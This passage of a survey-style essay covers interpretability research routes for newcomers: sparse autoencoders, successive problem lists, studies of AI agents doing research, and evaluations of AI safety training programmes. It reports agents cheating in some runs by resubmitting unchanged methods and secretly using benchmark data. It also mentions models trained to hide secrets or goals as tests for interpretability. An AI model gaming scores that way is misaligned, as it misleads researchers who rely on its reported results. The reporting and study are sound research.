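E and D are weight matrices, and b and c are offsets. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises the total activity in f, so that most of its entries are zero on any given input. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers call each entry of f a latent and hope that it corresponds to one recognisable property of the input.

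A small example shows how this can undo superposition. Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). An encoder that compares this with each direction gets 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 2, 0 and 0. The decoder then returns 2 × d₁, which is the original activation. The values 3, 1 and 1 would also rebuild it exactly, because the three directions cancel out when added together. But their total activity is 5 instead of 2, so they incur a larger penalty than the simpler 2, 0 and 0.

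If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the same encoder gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the rebuilt vector is half as long as it should be. The method therefore works best when few features are active at once.

### Why the old questions lost their appeal

Many of the 2022 problems, including most of those on learned features, treat neurons and attention heads as the natural parts of a network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review that shares its title with Kunvar's version of the list, Lee Sharkey and about 30 other researchers explain why the field moved away from this view. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and attention heads have the same problem. The evidence about heads includes Janiak's follow-up to the docstring circuit, which grew out of Nanda's list and helped to undermine the assumption behind many of its problems.

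In 2022, a beginner who wanted to know how a model separates the two meanings of "bat" would look through its neurons, but by 2024 they could look through an SAE's latents instead. Unlike SAEs, older methods such as principal component analysis can't find more directions than the activations have dimensions, which is a serious limitation if models use superposition.

A related tool, the transcoder, learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input using sparse latents. This lets researchers build circuits from latents instead of whole heads and layers.

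SAEs left some old problems open, such as why backup heads take over and how a network that sorts lists changes during training. But a newcomer who took up one of these questions in 2024 would have found fewer people interested in the answer.

### Apollo Research's replacement

In July 2024 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a new problem list. Its interpretability team had finished several projects and thought of more than it could take on. The team wrote that earlier lists such as Nanda's had been very useful for people entering the field, but that his no longer reflected what some researchers saw as the frontier. A commenter, presumably Nanda, agreed and said he took "zero offence".

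The list contains 46 ideas by a hand count. Each has the name of whoever proposed it, but there are no difficulty ratings, and the team warned that some ideas were vague. Three examples give a sense of the range:

- **Opposite directions.** A latent in an SAE can only be zero or positive. If a model represents something like temperature along one line, with hot at one end and cold at the other, the SAE needs two latents that point in opposite directions. The project is to find out whether SAEs trained on language models contain such pairs.
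- **AlexNet.** This image classifier from 2012 has only eight layers. The project is to train an SAE for each layer, label every feature, and map the connections between them, in the hope of a full description of the network.
- **A program in place of a model.** The researcher studies a tiny language model trained on children's stories and writes ordinary Python code for every rule they can find in its weights. They then measure how well the code predicts text compared with the model.

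Parts of the list were out of date almost as soon as it appeared. A commenter answered the first question for one SAE, trained on GPT-4's activations. Only 286 of its roughly 256,000 latents had a near-opposite partner (a cosine similarity below −0.9). For another idea, about how to initialise an SAE, the same commenter pointed to a paper whose appendix already had an answer.

Apollo's list relied much more heavily on a single method than Nanda's did. About 30 of its 46 ideas depended on SAEs or transcoders, including all 23 in the first and largest group. Nanda had spread his problems over nine areas, so one change of opinion was unlikely to affect them all.

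### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

In early 2025 Nanda told people applying to work with him through MATS, the mentoring programme, that he was now less excited about SAEs and more interested in models that reason at length. That September he wrote that the field was near the end of a fad for incremental SAE research, and he included some of his own papers in the criticism. By incremental research he meant small improvements to the method and papers that apply SAEs to a task just to see what happens. Fourteen months earlier, he had used the lack of SAEs in his old list as an example of why it was out of date.

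Some of Apollo's ideas fit his description of incremental work, such as comparing ways to shuffle an SAE's training data. Others aged better. The team wanted someone to release good transcoders and build tools for tracing paths through them, perhaps with the website Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia now lets anyone make attribution graphs, which use transcoders or close relatives of them. Nanda still recommended them in 2025.

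Sharkey and colleagues list technical reasons for doubting SAEs. One is that SAEs lose a lot of information when they reconstruct a model's activations. When researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Another is that the latents an SAE finds depend on its training data, although researchers had hoped SAEs would find a model's basic units. SAEs trained on general text usually lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had them.

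Sparsity may also be the wrong target. In the extreme case, an SAE could assign a separate latent to each example it has seen, which would make its descriptions as sparse as possible but explain nothing.

There are still reasons to keep working on SAEs. Sharkey and colleagues describe SAEs and related methods as the leading way to break a network into parts. SAE errors are partly predictable from the original activations, which suggests that better training might reduce them. Unlike probes, SAEs need no labels, so they can find concepts nobody thought to look for. In one test on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a single latent was more accurate than the official labels.

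Nanda accepts that last advantage. He recommends SAEs for exploring a phenomenon when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, and cites a study that traced emergent misalignment to latents associated with film villains. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still covers SAEs in its interpretability chapter, along with activation patching. Learning to use an SAE is therefore still worthwhile for beginners, but finding a slightly better way to train one is a much less promising first project than it seemed in 2024.

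The 2025 review may last longer than either list because its problems are broader. Sharkey and colleagues ask what a feature is, how to check an explanation, and how to predict what a model will do in a new situation. But they were writing for the field, and a newcomer at a weekend hackathon can't start on a question as broad as "what is a feature?" Nanda's list helped beginners because it named particular models, neurons and tools, but that detail also made it go out of date quickly.

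An old problem can still be good practice for a beginner's first throwaway projects. The age of a list matters more once the beginner wants other researchers to care about the result.

### What the newer questions ask for

Nanda grew more pessimistic about complete reverse engineering in mid-2024, around the time he wrote the notice, according to *Neel Nanda*, MATS's page for prospective applicants. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes how his team at Google DeepMind moved to tasks that stand in for real safety problems and whose results they can test on current models. The starter questions he now suggests reflect the same change.

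Some of them use models trained to hide a secret word or goal, which other people try to discover. In one such contest, teams using interpretability techniques came first and third, while a team using black-box methods, which don't look at the model's internals, came second. The results were too close to show that interpretability helped, but every team found out whether its answer was right.

Other projects test whether a simple method is useful. A linear probe gives each activation h a score of w · h + b and raises an alarm if the score is too high. Developers can use probes to watch for people trying to make biological weapons, and this takes little extra computation because the model has already calculated h. As with steering, a beginner has to show that the probe beats strong alternatives, such as asking a second language model to read the conversation.

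Reasoning models raise questions that hardly existed in 2022. One is whether a model that solves a hard maths problem after pages of working made steady progress or kept trying things until it got lucky. A researcher can test this by keeping the first k lines of a successful solution, having the model write the rest 50 times, and recording the share of correct answers. Suppose that share is 10% after 10 lines, 12% after 20, 11% after 30 and 90% after 31. Then line 31 probably contains the key idea, and the earlier lines probably made little progress towards it. A gradual rise from 10% to 90% would suggest steady progress.

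In 2022, finding a circuit was a result in itself because so few people had found one. Nanda now thinks researchers should also use the circuit to reveal something less obvious about the model. In most of the newer projects, success is defined without reference to circuits, for example by whether the team finds the secret or whether the probe beats the alternatives.

This standard makes wrong answers easier to catch, because a wrong guess at a secret word fails immediately, while a plausible but wrong explanation of an attention head can go uncorrected for years. Critics still say the field lacks such tests. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) cites an argument that interpretability has no criteria based on whether anyone can act on a finding, and that few findings have led to better performance.

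The newer standard has a weakness too, because a team can pass the test without understanding the model. Someone may extract a secret with a clever prompt and learn nothing about where the model stores it. Nanda doesn't mind this because he wants methods that work, but a beginner who hopes to learn how models compute might mind. A secret that researchers planted may also be easier to find than a goal the model acquired by accident.

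### Can AI agents do the projects instead?

Lists can also go out of date because software becomes able to solve the problems on them. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 84 small transformers that perform tasks such as counting, sorting and matching tokens. These tasks resemble the algorithmic problems that Nanda recommended for practice. Each transformer implements a short program, so Khan and colleagues knew what every part should do.

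The agent was told which parts belonged to the circuit. For each part, it looked at the activations, proposed a hypothesis, wrote code for an intervention to test it, and tried again if the test failed. The best language model at sorting the parts into five classes got 79% right, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common class. Another model correctly described the overall task for 83% of the networks. Written explanations of individual parts were weaker, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually started with sensible hypotheses and more often failed later, because their tests were incomplete, their code didn't run, or they never resolved their hypotheses.

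Tal Haklay and colleagues had tried a similar agent on six circuits from published papers, including the indirect object identification circuit. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, they report that its explanations came fairly close to those of human experts, but they warn that the underlying model may remember the papers. The published explanations were also sometimes wrong. One paper describes an attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Checking a published claim like this is the kind of first project Nanda suggests to newcomers.

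Agents do especially well when they can measure their own progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, out of small language models. This isn't interpretability, but the experiments were small enough for a beginner, with about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. Each agent worked for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing a method, running it, seeing its scores and trying again.

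Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that had one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agent's result was the best of about 150 attempts. Even so, a newcomer who spends a weekend trying to raise a benchmark score now competes with software that costs about $4 an hour.

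Agents did much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agent did all the engineering, including debugging rented GPUs and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. The researchers who had written the original papers rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

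One question was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it has seen before. The agent tried a handful of signals from the model's internals, found that none helped, and concluded that the internals offered no advantage. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". In the other project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In both projects, a second agent reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that recommendation too much weight. They usually responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

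Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one project with a different model. They plan to test newer models, and these failures may not last long.

None of the four studies tested agents on Nanda's list, but they suggest that agents could already do a good part of many A-rated problems. The list supplies the question, the networks are small, and the code is short. Agents are still bad at deciding whether a question is worth asking, whether an experiment is strong enough to reject an idea, and whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

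Agents are now best at the skills Nanda's guides tell beginners to learn first, such as writing and debugging experiments, which is a problem for that advice. Beginners may still need those skills to check an agent's work. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others secretly used benchmark data.

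Nanda's selection process suggests what he now expects of newcomers. In 2025 he asked MATS applicants to spend 12 to 20 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice, and he strongly recommended using language models. He wanted to see whether applicants chose an interesting problem, doubted their own results and taught him something new.

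## Did newcomers become researchers through these routes?

Nanda's application task shows him whether someone can already do research. It is much harder to find out how they learned, and whether they would have learned without a problem list, a guide or a hackathon.

### A survey after the first weekend

The organisers of the first interpretability hackathon, in November 2022, asked participants how likely they were to work on interpretability. The average likelihood among the 28 people who answered rose from 52.5% to 60%. It is unclear from the published summary whether people gave the lower figure before the hackathon or recalled it afterwards, when they might have exaggerated the change.

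Even at face value, this effect is small. An average of 52.5% means about 15 of the 28 expected to work on interpretability anyway, and 60% means about 17, so the weekend would have added two people.

The people who answered had also probably enjoyed the event more than those who didn't. About 70 people submitted a report. If all 28 respondents were among them and the other 42 didn't change their minds, the average rise in likelihood of working on interpretability was only 3 percentage points across the 70. If those 42 instead became 5 points less likely, the average didn't rise. A further 77 people signed up but never submitted a report.

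Someone who has just finished a first project and heard encouraging comments from Nanda may feel differently about continuing a month later, when it means giving up evenings or turning down a job. The organisers could have contacted the same people after a year and counted how many were doing interpretability research, but they don't seem to have published such a follow-up.

### Apart's totals

By November 2025, Apart Research had counted more than 5,000 participants across 45 hackathons, who had submitted 485 reports. It had supported 45 people in the Studio since December 2024. Since its founding, it had counted 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed publications, and 30 placements at more than 20 organisations.

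| Ratio | Value |
|---|---|
| Participants per hackathon | 111 |
| Participants per report | 10 |
| Participants per fellow | 48 |
| Fellows per peer-reviewed publication | 5 |
| Participants per placement | 167 |

Ten participants per report is surprisingly high, since the first event had only about three submitters per report. If that ratio was typical, only about 1,450 of the 5,000 participants submitted anything, and there was one placement for every 48 submitters. Apart may also have counted people again each time they entered.

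These figures cover all of Apart's work on AI safety, so they are weak evidence about interpretability in particular. Some of the 105 fellows may not have come through a hackathon, because partners can commission a fellowship without one. The figures also come from a fundraising post meant to persuade donors.

The totals are also approximate. In an appeal about five months earlier, Apart Research reported 3,500 participants, 42 hackathons and 26 placements, but the same numbers of fellows and publications as in the November post. The November post reports several newly accepted papers, so its publication total was probably out of date. It also says Apart had run five hackathons since June, although the hackathon total had risen by only three.

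"Placement" is also a broad category. Apart's reply in a 2025 forum thread, *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, lists jobs at Google DeepMind and Anthropic alongside a start-up founder and a post at AIforAnimals. The clearest interpretability jobs are four research lead positions on a new team at Martian, which works on routers. Apart also says that 30–40% of hackathon participants are mid-career technical people, so some of those hired had years of professional experience before they met Apart.

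### What a place costs

Apart has quoted donors different unit costs at different times. The 2025 hackathon figures are calculated from its statements that $50,000 pays for three events, $200 for three participants, and $12,500 for an event with 300 or more people.

| Appeal | One hackathon | One participant | Studio place | Fellowship place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research, late 2024 | – | from $30 | – | $3,000 (direct costs) |
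| Apart Research, mid-2025 | $16,700 | $67 | – | $5,000 |
| Apart Research, November 2025 | $12,500 | $42 or less | $1,000 | $5,000 |

These sums exclude the free computing that partners provide, which for the Studio and the Fellowship is worth at least as much as the sums themselves. They are averages, and Apart expects adding one person to an existing group to cost less than the average. At about five fellows per publication, the fellowship places behind each paper cost around $24,000, close to the $25,000 that Apart quoted in mid-2025.

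Apart raised about $680,000 in the year before its mid-2025 appeal and had 26 placements over two and a half years, or about ten a year. If it spent what it raised, that is roughly $65,000 per placement. This isn't the cost of producing a researcher, because the money also paid for papers and for everyone who left earlier. If half of the people placed would have found similar jobs without Apart, the cost of each additional researcher doubles to $130,000.

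Lists and guides require far fewer resources. They took up Nanda's time, but reaching another reader takes no extra time or money, so they could be worthwhile even if very few readers went on to research careers.

### What people credit

Philip Quirke is the best-documented case in interpretability. He had been a software architect, developer and analyst and had managed teams of up to 30 people, according to his profile at the research organisation FAR.AI. According to Apart Research, he had no AI experience when he arrived. He entered the July 2023 hackathon with an untested idea about addition, became a fellow, and then wrote five papers and won $90,000 in grants. He later worked at FAR.AI and Martian, and he calls his time at Apart a "transformation".

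His work improved between the weekend report and the later publications, which supports part of this story. The papers can't show what he would have done if he had never heard of Apart. Still, someone established in another profession probably had fewer other ways into the field than a graduate student in machine learning.

Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at Anthropic, estimates that Apart's Fellowship gave him "1.5–2 years of counterfactual career progress". By that estimate, he might have reached the same point without it, but later. Speeding up someone's career is valuable if the work is urgent, though it is a different benefit from bringing in someone who would never have entered the field.

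Sami Jawhar's route depended more directly on a hackathon. Apart Research says he joined METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, largely because of his hackathon project. He appears to be the hire described in Apart's mid-2025 appeal, a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics who had entered a hackathon that METR co-hosted in March 2024. METR got to see his work on a problem it cared about, which a job application might not have shown, though he may have learned little that weekend that he couldn't have learned elsewhere.

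Two other people whose projects appear earlier also stayed in the field. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, from the team that found "loud facts", was Apart's research director by mid-2025. Before the hackathon, he had earned a doctorate in quantum optics and worked as an AI engineer at several start-ups, so he didn't learn most of his research skills there. Clement Neo, who helped find the "an" neuron, was a research engineer at Singapore's AI safety institute and assisted Apart's researchers part-time.

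Apart had a financial reason to look for stories like these. In the 2025 thread, its representative says the team had underestimated how much anecdotes matter to funders and had used too few in grant applications. Participants then supplied personal stories for the campaign. People who stopped after a weekend, or regretted spending months on a fellowship, had much less reason to contribute.

Careers credited to a list or a guide are much harder to find than careers credited to a hackathon. Heimersheim and Janiak credit Nanda's list with the idea for their docstring project, but they were already in a mentoring programme and were describing the origin of a research question, not of their careers. The lack of such accounts doesn't mean the list had less effect than the hackathons. Hackathon organisers have a register of participants and need testimonials, while someone can read a guide, practise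 for a month and apply for a job without its author knowing.

### Surveys of longer programmes

MATS published a more careful survey than most. In 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programmes answered, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 78% were working on alignment in a job, in an internship or independently. The true share among all alumni of these programmes was therefore between 36%, if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, and 90%, if all of them did.

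Among MATS alumni who reported a publication, 78% said it "possibly" or "probably" would not have existed without the programme. But "possibly" can express a lot of doubt, and few people can reliably say what they would have done without it. Also, 30% of alumni would have taken part without any stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into the field.

The survey suggests that lists and guides lack what alumni valued most, mentors and peers. Of the alumni, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. A hackathon provides peers, but only for a weekend.

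EleutherAI's summer programme of 2025 is closer to the beginner routes, since it was remote and had no budget. More than 500 people applied, EleutherAI accepted 142, and 99 were still active at the end. Their projects led to at least four workshop papers, which were the first publications for most of the participants involved. One participant, a physicist, went straight on to MATS. He thought the summer had made him look like an aspiring machine learning researcher instead of someone "bandwagoning to AI", which helped his application but doesn't show that his research improved.

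### What would they have done otherwise?

The effect of a programme is the difference between what its participants went on to do and what the same people would have done without it. Nobody can observe the second, so an evaluator has to estimate it from other people. If the comparison group differs from the participants in ability or motivation, the result mixes two things:

observed gap = effect of the programme + gap that would have existed anyway

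Suppose that 30% of fellows have an AI safety job after 18 months, compared with 10% of rejected applicants. If 22% of the fellows would have found one regardless, the programme caused only 8 of the 20 percentage points, and selection explains the other 12. (These numbers are invented.)

Robert Wiblin, introducing his 2025 interview with Nanda, wrote that interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. The lists and hackathons may have contributed to this growth, but they may also have attracted people who were already on their way to becoming researchers.

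*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined what 17 programmes, including Apart, ARENA and MATS, had published about their results. None had published any comparison group, and only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist from outside AI safety with no stake in any of the programmes, concludes that nobody can tell whether they work.

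### How to find out

Random admission would give the clearest answer. Apart could choose twice as many promising hackathon participants as the Studio has room for, admit half of them at random, and count how many in each group were doing research 18 months later. The two groups would differ only by chance before the Studio began.

The difficulty is getting enough participants. If 20% of those who lose the draw become researchers, a study with 50 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45%, by the standard formula. Detecting a rise to 30% would take about 290 people in each group. Only 45 people went through the Studio in its first year, so several programmes would have to pool their applicants.

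Ryan Kidd of MATS raised other objections in the discussion below the audit. He argued that mentors volunteer their time and want the strongest applicants, and that each group of fellows matters too much to choose less carefully when powerful AI may be only a few years away. One commenter called random admission unfair to applicants. Another replied that a lottery should be ethically fine if the ranking of good applicants is mostly noise and the organisers explain the rules in advance.

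Thomas-Walters prefers a method that wouldn't change who is admitted. Programmes already score their applicants, so they could compare the later jobs and papers of people just above the cut-off with those of people just below it. These are mostly public, so no survey is needed. Near the cut-off, the scores do little to distinguish stronger applicants from weaker ones. She cites one senior researcher's reassessment of 60 junior researchers, in which the two strongest performers had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

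That comparison measures the effect only on borderline applicants. A commenter with experience at ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, objected that the top three people in a group of fifteen often have more impact than the other twelve combined. Another commenter also suggested that a few people may account for much of the impact. Thomas-Walters replied to the second commenter that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field without a fellowship. A programme may therefore make less difference to them than their later work suggests.

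Where there are no scores, an evaluator can match each participant with someone who didn't take part but has similar education, work experience and earlier publications. EleutherAI's 350 or more rejected applicants would be a good source of matches. EleutherAI called its review process "somewhat chaotic", which may help, because more arbitrary decisions should make the accepted and rejected applicants more alike. But matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded, most obviously in motivation.

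Hackathons and guides need a different study design because they don't reject anyone. Hackathon organisers could, for example, offer travel money to a random half of the people who sign up and see whether that half goes on to do more research. A university group could send a guide to randomly chosen students and arrange weekly check-ins for them. Some of the other students would find the guide anyway, which would make its effect look smaller.

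Even a study that found a clear effect on careers would not show whether the field had gained any researchers. If the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, a placement changes who has the job but not how much research gets done. According to one review that Thomas-Walters cites, an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026, and the main shortages are of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda thought interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research, though it still needed people. Employers could supply some of the missing evidence with little effort by recording, each time they hired a former participant, who else had reached the final round and what the employer would have done if that participant hadn't applied.
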